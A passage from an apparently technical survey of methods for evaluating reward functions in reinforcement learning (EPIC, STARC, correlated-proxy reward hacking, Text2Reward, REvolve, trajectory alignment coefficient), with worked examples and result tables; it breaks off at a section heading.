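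Mirage is analogous to reward code that misreads a variable. The cup code that mistakes `water_height` for the depth of water in the cup is wrong only on steps that raise or lower the cup, so a sample in which the robot carries the cup at a steady height would not reveal the error.

Sampling more widely creates another problem, because the canonical form averages over pairs of states drawn independently, and many of those pairs are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes a variant called DARD that uses the environment's transitions. Reward code has a related weakness, since a term that computes speed from the change in position will return a huge number when the two states put the robot on opposite sides of a room. *Reward Distance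 Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the errors in the canonical form when only a few transitions are available, which is the usual situation outside small grids.

### Bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's theorem bounds the wrong quantity, because the size of a reward function, ‖R‖, is a poor measure of how much return is at stake. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 whenever the cup jumps between rooms in one step, which cannot happen. On possible moves, one gives 1 for being at the table and the other gives 1 for staying away from it. If the sample includes the jumps, their large shared rewards dominate the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to 0, even though the two functions have opposite optimal policies. EPIC's theorem still holds, because the 1,000s also make ‖R‖ so large that the bound allows almost any loss.

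Their alternative divides the loss by the range of returns available in the environment, from the worst policy to the best. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

This covers any pair of policies, including half-trained ones, whereas Gleave and colleagues' EPIC bound covers only optimal policies. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, there are policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂, but switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂) under R₁. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and completeness means that a large distance implies a large one.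 Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, while EPIC is neither. They also prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

To get there, a STARC distance puts each reward function through two steps before comparing them. One choice for the first step is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now drawn from the places where action a in state s really leads, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. V plays the part of a potential, so any shaping cancels. Averaging over real outcomes also removes impossible transitions and luck that the agent cannot influence. If a step towards the table spills the water half the time whatever the robot does, then paying 2 for a dry arrival and 0 for a wet one gives the same average as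 paying 1 for each, and STARC treats the two as equivalent. The second step divides the result by its size. The distance is then an ordinary one, for example the Euclidean distance, between the two standardised functions. In the three-place example, this canonical form gives the same −1/3 and 2/3 as EPIC's.

The drawback is that STARC's distance holds for one environment, whereas EPIC's holds for any dynamics with the same states and actions. In the spill example, the two rewards are equivalent only while the robot has no control over spilling, so they could stop being equivalent for a better robot, or for a real one after training in simulation. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute the distance with the dynamics of whichever environment matters, but this helps only if that environment is available for sampling.

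In small random environments with 32 states, over 49,152 pairs of reward functions, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. The STARC distance built in the same way reached 0.856, and 0.873 with another choice of norm. Most reward code written by language models has been for robot tasks, which are continuous and therefore harder, since the theory assumes finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance by sampling for a simulated two-joint arm. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the reference reward, which should score 0, scored 0.90, a random reward scored 1.38, and the reference with its sign reversed scored 1.71. The order was correct, so such estimates can rank several candidate rewards, but a single value means little on its own.

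### Correlation that training destroys

As Skalse and colleagues note, optimising a reward shifts the distribution away from the recorded data on which the reward looked accurate, and no choice of formula removes this limit. Mirage is a constructed case in which a reward has a tiny error on the test data, but optimising it ruins the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this shift.

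This definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is a positive number r. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated among human drivers. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

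The same thing happened in all five of their environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model with a learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
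| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The proxy was correlated with the true reward in every environment before training, so a check on ordinary data would have passed all five. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far one can trust a proxy. Measure the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

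where χ² measures how much the states and actions that the new policy visits differ from those that the base policy visits. With r = 0.9, a proxy improvement of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true reward must have improved by at least 1.25. If the policy has drifted to a χ² of 25, the right-hand side is about −0.2, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss. Penalising drift during training kept the true reward above the base policy's in all five environments, though for pandemic restrictions the best result, −10.24, was far from the −2.65 that the true reward allowed. The researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer without the true reward could not look up. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds another training method on the same definition.

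The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything with zero probability under the base policy, and computing r requires the true reward. The definition also depends heavily on the choice of base policy. If the base policy for the cup robot is to rush, spill and stop short, a trained robot that spills and reaches the table has improved on it and isn't reward hacking by this definition. Shaping can distort the correlation too, because the correlation skips the canonical step. The shaped reward R′ has r = 0 under a robot that moves at random, so it does not qualify as a proxy, even though its best policy is also best under the true reward.

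### Distances on code that a model wrote

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, applies EPIC to generated reward code. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards inside the search loops of four published systems, including Eureka, without access to the reference reward. The tasks were ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four movement tasks from the MuJoCo simulator. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each of five search rounds and the reward supplied with the environment.

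The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the robot-arm tasks, distances were about 0.2 for three of the systems and 0.3 for the fourth, against 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, against 0.74. By the EPIC formula, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 between the canonical rewards, and 0.45 to about 0.6. These results are clearer than the raw correlations in the Eureka paper, and they suggest that current models produce roughly the right reward at the first attempt.

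Searching did not bring the code closer to the reference reward. Across the 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly between the first round and the last in one case and rose in ten. The distance also did not predict how well the trained policies scored. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

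There are several possible reasons. The regret bounds concern the worst case, and at distances of 0.2 or more EPIC's bound is probably too loose to be informative. Each policy trained for only a million steps, so the score also depends on how quickly an agent learns from a reward. The robot-arm tasks were scored by success rate, but the reference was a dense reward with helper terms for reaching and grasping, and a good reward may use different helper terms. The researchers also sampled their transitions from a competent policy, the kind of sample that completely failed to detect the problem with Mirage. A generated reward with a loophole in states that such a policy rarely visits would get a small distance in this test.

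*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to a vision-language model that scores images directly, without reward code. Fine-tuning lowered the distance to the true reward in every environment tested.

### When the reference is wrong

All these distances need a reference reward. Muslimani and colleagues consider this a serious limit for reward design, since a designer who already has the right reward function rarely needs another, except a shaped version that speeds up learning. The distances therefore suit benchmarks, where a reference exists and the aim is to test how well a model can reproduce it from a sentence.

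The reference also has to be right. The expert reward for Eureka's kettle task has no term for pouring, so generated code at distance 0 from it would also fail to reward pouring. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the reference is 0.2 from what the designer wants and the generated code is 0.2 from the reference, the code is between 0 and 0.4 from what the designer wants. But nobody can measure the first of these distances, because the designer's intent exists only in their head.

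Some reference rewards shipped with benchmarks are flawed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks that it did not use in its EPIC tests. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a result of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable reward. Laidlaw and colleagues had the same problem in their language-model experiment, where the "true" reward was a larger learned model. They left out the run that would have trained on it, because enough optimisation could hack that reward too.

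When there is no reference reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several candidate rewards with each other and trusting the larger clusters, reasoning that different methods have arrived at similar answers there. This argument is weaker for code from a single language model. Sixteen samples from one prompt are based on the same sentence and variable names, so if `water_height` leads to an error in one sample, it will probably lead to the same error in most of the others, and the incorrect samples would form the largest cluster.

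## Text2Reward and REvolve: people judging the resulting behaviour

A designer with no reference reward or task metric can still watch the trained agent and judge whether it did the right thing. Ma and colleagues did this for one task, asking students to compare two videos of Eureka's humanoid. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used human judgement for every task that lacked an expert reward. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) went further, using human judgement to choose which reward functions the search keeps.

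### Text2Reward on tasks with an expert reward

In Text2Reward, GPT-4 receives an instruction and a description of the simulator, written as Python classes by experts on that simulator. In some runs it also receives the instruction and expert reward code for the most similar other task as an example. The system runs each new reward function and returns any error message to GPT-4. This feedback cut the share of faulty functions from about 10% to nearly zero. The system then trains a policy with the resulting function.

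The 17 manipulation tasks come from two robot-arm benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the expert-written rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. On 13 tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards matched or beat those trained on the expert's in both success rate and learning speed, and on four they did better.

The instructions made some of this easier by specifying what counts as success. "Turn on a faucet by rotating its handle" is followed by the exact condition, that the handle's joint position exceeds a target value, and the two cabinet tasks have similar wording. Xie and colleagues attribute one of the wins, on opening a door, to the generated code leaving out the final stage of the expert's reward, which is for bringing the door to rest. This made the task easier to learn. They note that the robot then finishes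 the task slightly differently, which may not show up in a success rate.

### Six behaviours judged from video

For locomotion, Xie and colleagues had no expert rewards to compare with. They chose three behaviours for the Hopper, a one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions (move forward, front flip, back flip), and three for the Ant, a four-legged robot (move forward, lie down, wave the right front leg). They recorded 100 runs of each behaviour, watched the videos and agreed on whether each run had succeeded.

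| Behaviour | Runs judged successful, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hopper, move forward | 100 |
| Hopper, front flip | 99 |
| Hopper, back flip | 100 |
| Ant, move forward | 94 |
| Ant, lie down | 98 |
| Ant, wave leg | 95 |

The 600 verdicts came from judges who had built the system, knew which instruction each video belonged to and had no rival policy to compare it with. The paper gives no criteria for what counts as a flip or a wave. The judges settled each case by agreement, so there is no record of how often they first disagreed. The 100 runs measure how consistently a trained policy behaves, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would write a good reward for a flip.

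The back-flip code shows that people can judge a behaviour successful even when the reward doesn't specify it. The code rewards the speed at which the foot joint turns, in either direction. It adds the robot's forward speed, multiplies that term by ten when the robot moves backwards, and subtracts large penalties if the robot is too low, too slow or has its leg bent the wrong way. No term measures the rotation of the body, and nothing in the code ranks a back flip above a front flip. The judges said the policy did a back flip in all 100 runs, but another training run on the same function could plausibly have produced something else.

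### How comments changed the code

After training, a user of Text2Reward can watch videos of the resulting behaviour, describe what went wrong and ask for a change. GPT-4 then rewrites the reward. Xie and colleagues acted as the user, looking only at the videos and the learning curve.

In one case the problem was the instruction, "Control the Ant to lie down", which doesn't specify which way up the Ant should be. The user didn't like the result and commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". Taken literally, "top down" and "bottom up" describe the same pose, but GPT-4 apparently guessed the meaning, and with the next policy the Ant lay the right way.

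Stacking one cube on another failed for a different reason. The instruction said that the gripper must let go of the cube at the end, and the first reward function included this. It gave 5 per step once the cube rested on the other one and the gripper had released it, and about 3 per step for holding the cube in the right place. The robot still never let go, probably because a clumsy release knocks the cube out of place and drops the reward from 3 to 1 or less, so the robot had to go through lower rewards before it could discover the higher one.

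The user wrote that the robot should release the cube after stacking it. GPT-4 raised the reward for a released cube to 10 and added a penalty of 3 for holding on once the cube was in place. It also added a bonus of 3 for letting go, but as printed, that line runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never receive the bonus. The new policy succeeded some of the time. The next comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably", which a user without training in reinforcement learning would not write.

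With an example in the prompt, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. The improvement was smaller without an example. Xie and colleagues tried only three initial reward functions for each kind of prompt.

### REvolve: turning comparisons into a score

Hazra and colleagues argue, as the Gran Turismo researchers do, that a good task metric can be as hard to write as a good reward, so REvolve replaces Eureka's metric with human choices.

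The evaluators see two video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, from policies trained on different reward functions. They pick the one they prefer or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs work, such as lane keeping or smooth steering. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns the choices into scores. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A, with score a, meets policy B, with score b, the expected result for A is

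E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and A's new score is a + 32 · (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two policies at 1500, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. If a policy at 1400 beats one at 1600, E is only 0.24 and it gains 24 points. The reverse result, which is what the scores predict, moves each score by just 8 points.

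REvolve uses these scores to choose which reward functions to build on and which new ones to keep. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 new functions, either by changing one term of an existing function or by combining terms from two. Functions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. The functions are split into 13 groups that evolve largely separately to preserve variety, and a new function joins its group only if its score is at least the group's average. Eureka, by contrast, keeps only the best function from each round.

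The ticked boxes go into GPT-4's prompt as text. In one example, the evaluators liked the car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns but not its steering. GPT-4 then changed the smoothness term from exp(−t·s/0.1) to exp(−t·s²/0.1²), where s is the spread of recent steering actions and t is a constant. With t = 1, the reward for a spread of 0.2 fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but the reward for a spread of 0.05 rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The new term gives less reward for jerky steering but more for a slight wobble, so whether it addressed the complaint depends on how much the car was wobbling.

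### REvolve's results against expert rewards

The three tasks are driving a simulated car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a simulated five-fingered hand. Ten volunteers judged 20 pairs each in every generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements in one search. Hazra and colleagues then took the best policy from each method and had evaluators who had played no part in the search compare them in pairs.

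| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The expert-written reward came last in every task. It trails REvolve by about 180 points, which by the Elo formula means people would prefer the REvolve policy about three times out of four. The smaller gaps are not reliable. On the humanoid task, REvolve is 29 points ahead of Eureka with human judgement, and one more win for Eureka would have reversed the order. The same goes for the 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver. Elo scores are also relative, so the top score in the humanoid column doesn't mean the humanoid runs well. Only the driving column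 has an outside reference, the human driver.

Hazra and colleagues also scored the policies with hand-written metrics. This test is more independent than Eureka's because, when people judged the behaviour, the metrics did not affect which reward functions became parents.

| Metric | REvolve, human judgement | REvolve, automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (speed and lane position) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
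| Humanoid's average speed | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Hand's score for opening the door quickly | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The hand's scores correspond to opening the door in about 183 steps and 302 steps. The expert's driving reward reached 0.65, even though Hazra and colleagues had tuned its weights on this same metric, trying 17 settings. Selecting by human judgement thus scored higher on the metric than selecting by the metric itself, although each method was run with only two random seeds. Part of the reason may be that ticked boxes give GPT-4 more information than a single number does.

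### Style and caution

Success rates don't capture some of the differences that people notice. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open a cabinet by its handle or by the edge of the door. Both count as success, but using the handle is less likely to damage the furniture. For the humanoid, REvolve's prompt asked for movement that is "more human like", while the metric counted only speed and staying upright. On that metric, Eureka with human judgement and REvolve with the automatic metric performed about equally. The evaluators preferred the Eureka humanoid by 43 points, but rated the two methods equally on the door task, where style matters less. The 43-point gap is weak evidence, though it is in the expected direction.

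An average can also hide a lack of caution. Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on the best driving reward in a simulated town with more moving traffic. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps there and scored 0.75 on the metric. The REvolve policy lasted 135 steps on average before a crash or a speed violation ended the run, and scored 0.68. Anyone who watched both drives to the end would hardly call them close. (The researchers suspect the policy's vision, which sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward may not be to blame.)

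### Forces and rare events

People watching a video can see how a robot moves but not how much effort its motors use. The expert's reward for the humanoid penalises large motor commands, and the expert's reward for the hand penalises fast joint movements. REvolve's winning functions for those tasks have neither penalty, and the evaluators ranked both policies first. Hazra and colleagues do not report motor effort, so it is unclear whether the preferred humanoid strains its joints more. DrEureka's lab tests suggest that leaving out such penalties could matter on a real robot.

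Rare failures are easy to miss in a small sample. In one REvolve generation, 200 comparisons show 400 clips, so each of the 16 new policies appears at most 25 times on average. If a car does something dangerous in one clip out of 50, there is a 60% chance that it does so in none of 25 clips. Text2Reward's 100 runs per task are more likely to reveal such failures, but 100 successes out of 100 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

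### Disagreement and cost

Evaluators also disagree with each other, and an Elo score doesn't show it. If two policies start at 1500 and two evaluators disagree about which is better, the scores end at about 1499 and 1501, almost the same as if both evaluators had called a tie. Hazra and colleagues don't report how often their evaluators agreed, though the Gran Turismo researchers did collect that figure. Evaluators also choose the clip they prefer, which may not be the one that better follows the designer's instruction. The judges in Text2Reward knew exactly what the instruction meant, but they were judging their own work.

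In *ICPL* (in-context preference learning), Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran the same tasks with simulated and real judges. In each of five rounds, the judge sees videos of six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then uses the reward functions behind those two to write six new ones. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, which makes 45 over five rounds. Choosing the overall winner adds four more, for a total of 49.

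The simulated judge always picks the policies with the highest and lowest task scores, so its labels contain no mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe the labels from real people as significantly noisier and report that the method still worked. They also note that a simulated judge cannot show what happens when people are unable to rank two videos, or when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human noise, however, because the simulated trials used GPT-4 and the human trials used the newer GPT-4o. One further task, making a humanoid "jump like a real human", had no metric that could have replaced the human judge. Human choices led to a policy that bends both legs and lands stably.

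Judging behaviour takes a moderate amount of human time. REvolve's 1,400 judgements cover 2,800 clips, or 23 to 31 hours of video if evaluators watch the clips in each pair one after the other. Training the driving policies took about 350 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The larger burden is that people can judge a reward function only after a policy has trained on it, and they have to return for every generation. Muslimani and colleagues avoid this by collecting human rankings of trajectories before any training.

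### Faults that the evaluators could not see

The evaluators in REvolve never see the code, and two of the winning functions contain faults that are obvious from reading it. The driving reward adds a speed term, a lane term and a smoothness term, then caps the total at 1. Within the target range of 9 to 10.5 m/s, the speed term alone is at least 1.5, so the total is 1 whether the car keeps to the centre of its lane or weaves, as long as it doesn't crash. The trained car still scored 0.84 on a metric in which lane position counts for half, perhaps because weaving tends to end in a collision.

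The winning function for the hand contains the term −exp(−d/10), where d is the distance from the palm to the door handle. The term is −1 when the palm touches the handle and rises towards 0 as the palm moves away, so it rewards the hand for staying away from the handle. Over the short distances involved, the effect is less than 0.1 per step, and the bonus of 100 for opening the door easily outweighs it. The evaluators saw the hand open doors quickly and had no reason to suspect the term. The expert-written reward that it beat, as Hazra and colleagues print it, has the same fault, because it adds 0.1 times the distance to the handle instead of subtracting it.

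## The trajectory alignment coefficient: checking a reward against human rankings

Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a person's ranking of recorded trajectories agrees with a ranking of the same trajectories by their return under a reward function. A script computes each return by calling the reward function on every recorded step and adding up the results. This requires no training run, reference reward or task metric. The person has to rank the trajectories only once to check any number of reward functions, whereas people who judge trained policies have to judge new ones for each reward function.

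### Counting pairs

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 that compares the trajectories two at a time. A pair is concordant if the person and the reward function put the same run first, and discordant if they put different runs first. With P concordant pairs and Q discordant ones, the coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

X₀ counts the pairs that tie in the reward's ranking but not in the person's, and Y₀ counts the pairs that tie in the person's but not in the reward's. Pairs that tie in both are not counted. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If no pairs tie, it equals the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.6 means the reward orders 80% of the pairs as the person does.

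The tie counts matter because reward code often gives different runs the same return. REvolve's winning driving reward, for example, gives 1 at every step in the target speed range, wherever the car is in its lane. Two equally long runs in that range would tie even if one kept to the centre and the other weaved. A person would rank the centred run higher, so the coefficient would fall below 1.

For the cup robot, the designer ranked the runs A (careful, arrives), C (careful, stops short), B (spills, arrives), D (spills, stops short). The original code ranks them B, A, D, C. This table shows which run of each pair ranks higher under the original code and under two versions with a spill penalty.

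| Pair | Designer | Original code | Spill penalty 8 | Spill penalty 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| A and C | A | A | A | A |
| A and D | A | A | A | A |
| B and C | C | B | B | C |
| B and D | B | B | B | B |
| C and D | C | D | C | C |
| Coefficient | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The original code gets three pairs right and three wrong, so its coefficient is 0. In all three wrong pairs, one run kept the water in the cup and the other spilled it, and the code ranked the spill higher. This strongly suggests that the code needs a penalty for spilling. With a penalty of 8, only B and C are still in the wrong order, so the penalty needs to be higher. Raising it to 14 brings the coefficient to 1, without any robot training.

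The coefficient is less informative than the list of pairs. Any penalty between 3 and 13.5 gives a coefficient of 0.67, so a designer who raised the penalty from 4 to 13 would see no improvement. At a penalty of exactly 3, C and D both have a return of −3, which makes four concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie, and the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

The version of the code that misreads `water_height` scores −0.67 because it orders only one pair of runs, B and C, correctly. The ranking exposes the mistake because runs A and B include the robot lowering the cup to the table.

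The sparse reward for a full cup on the table scores 0.71 because runs B, C and D tie. The reward still ranks A first, so a coefficient below 1 does not always mean that the top-ranked behaviour is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues want the lower ranks to count because an agent that learns while it works will spend time on lower-ranked behaviour.

The coefficient can also compare policies whose behavior varies between runs, by using their expected returns. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward function assigns a return of 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The human and reward rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67. The return for a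 crash would have to be below −90 to correct the order.

### Changes that should not affect the score

Two reward functions that rank everything alike should get the same coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of endless runs, and therefore the coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair share their distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can change the order. Suppose one run starts at the counter with a return of 8, and another starts in the doorway with a return of 6. Shaping with a potential of 5 at the counter and 0 elsewhere lowers the first return to 3 and leaves the second at 6, which reverses their order. The researchers also prove that some potential can always change a pair's order when the starting distributions differ.

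They also prove that multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference, again for runs that never end, where a constant β adds β/(1 − γ) to every return. Real episodes end, often at different lengths, so the result no longer holds. Adding 0.2 per step to the original cup code turns the step penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1. The returns of A, B, C and D become 16, 13.5, 5 and 3, and the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.67. The code still ignores the water, and it scores better because the two runs that kept the water in the cup were also the slow ones.

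### How many runs a person has to rank

Ranking 12 trajectories takes about 30 comparisons if the person sorts them efficiently, while one REvolve search takes 1,400 judgements. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether so few trajectories are enough in the Hungry-Thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues had used. They computed the coefficients of 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared them with the coefficients from 1,200 trajectories, repeating each test 50 times. The average correlation, also measured with Kendall's tau, was 0.80 for 10 trajectories, 0.83 for 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. A correlation of 0.83 means that about one pair of reward functions in 12 would change order. That is probably good enough to discard bad candidates but not to choose between close ones.

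This result may not carry over to a robot with many joints, which can go wrong in more ways than an agent on a 4-by-4 grid. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that comparing trajectories from a single region of the state space can miss errors elsewhere, and they recommend including clearly different behaviours. They stopped agents at different points in training, then drew four trajectories each from the poor, middling and good agents.

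### Eleven people choosing between rewards

The same researchers tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. They showed 11 practitioners, all of whom had done reinforcement learning research, videos of 12 Hungry-Thirsty runs and a ranking of the runs that supposedly came from a domain expert. The participants then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. They made some choices with only the reward functions, some with the coefficients as well, and some with both the coefficients and a chart of how the two rankings differed. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the task metric than agents trained on the other.

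| Information given | Share of successful choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and chart | 0.95 | 1.83 |

With the reward functions alone, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, while three others got every choice right. Participants took roughly twice as long without the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time needed to make the ranking.

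The study is good evidence that reward code is hard to read and that a single number helps. It is weaker evidence that the coefficient identifies good rewards, because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric rather than a person, and the same metric decided which choices were successful. The choices were also quite clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, against 30 to 52 for the better one. The worse function in each of those pairs seems to contain the mistake that Booth and colleagues had seen, a reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Candidate rewards from a language model may differ in less obvious ways.

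### Tuning a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and used human preferences. In the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. The reward function has eight terms, for distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of each of the two engines, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips, without seeing any numbers, and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of these pairs and set the eight weights to match the researcher's preferences. All eleven could see the returns of both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

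For each participant's final weights, the researchers trained a lander five times and measured how often it touched down on the pad. The success rate averaged 0.63 for the six who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for the other five (p = 0.04). Those who saw it also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on the 7-point scale. Everyone could have counted the correct pairs, so the gain seems to come from having the count done for them. But the groups are small enough that one person can shift the average a lot. Among the five who didn't see the coefficient, only one participant's weights produced any successful landings.

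The individual results, printed in an appendix, show how well the coefficient predicts what training will produce.

| Coefficient of the final weights | Landings on the pad | Saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | no |
| 0.41 | 0% | no |
| 0.42 | 0% | yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | no |
| 0.62 | 100% | yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | no |
| 0.68 | 0% | no |
| 0.73 | 17% | yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | yes |
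| 0.81 | 99% | yes |

All three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely. Above 0.6, the coefficient is much less informative. Agents trained on the game's default reward, which scores 0.62, land every time, while agents trained on one participant's reward, which scores 0.68, never land. If the scores cover all 148 pairs, the two rewards order 120 and 124 pairs correctly, respectively.

The reward that scored 0.68 is very similar to the participant's reward that scored 0.62 and produced a lander that landed every time. Both give −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing. The main difference is that the first, which failed in training, also subtracts 0.1 for each step in which an engine fires. That penalty probably improved its coefficient, because the person who labelled the clips preferred a quick crash to a long hover that wasted fuel and still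 ended in a crash. In training, the same penalty may have taught the lander to leave its engines off before it had learned to land. Firing the main engine for 100 steps subtracts 10, which cancels the reward for a safe landing. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for why the reward agreed well with human rankings of finished runs but worked badly for training.

### Learning the weights

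The participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so Muslimani and colleagues went on to automate the tuning. A training algorithm cannot follow the coefficient directly, because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays flat in between, as the spill penalty showed. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

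where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if the second, and α controls the steepness. The function tanh runs smoothly from −1 to 1. A pair with the right order and a large difference in return contributes almost 1, one with the wrong order and a large difference contributes almost −1, and as α grows the average approaches the coefficient.

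The usual loss for learning rewards from preferences is cross-entropy, which has a large gradient on any pair the reward function ranks badly wrong. Soft-TAC's gradient on such pairs is close to zero, which helps when the label is a mistake. In an example with four correct labels and one false one, the false label kept pulling the weight back under cross-entropy but had almost no effect under Soft-TAC. The researchers prove that label errors do not change the best solution, provided each pair's label is wrong less than half the time and some reward function in the class fits all the correct labels. The proof assumes that α grows without limit, whereas the experiments used α = 1.

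On Lunar Lander, ten sets of weights learned from the 148 preferences had coefficients between 0.81 and 0.88. Landers trained on these weights reached the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Landers trained on the default reward reached the pad every time, despite its much lower coefficient of 0.62.

Results from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 support the same conclusion. To get a fast driver, the researchers learned the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. Soft-TAC and cross-entropy produced rewards with almost the same coefficient (0.97 and 0.965), but their progress weights were about 7 and 0.5, and their average lap times were 270.7 and 277.7 seconds. To get a timid driver, the researchers learned weights for overtaking and collisions. The Soft-TAC rewards had a coefficient of about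 −0.27, so they ordered more of the ranked pairs wrongly than correctly, perhaps because of the fixed terms. The trained cars were still timid, with 1.0 collisions per race against 4.4 for the default reward, so a low coefficient does not always lead to the wrong behaviour. The researchers picked the most timid checkpoints for every method, which makes the absolute figures look better but does not bias the comparison.

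### CARD: preferences from success and failure

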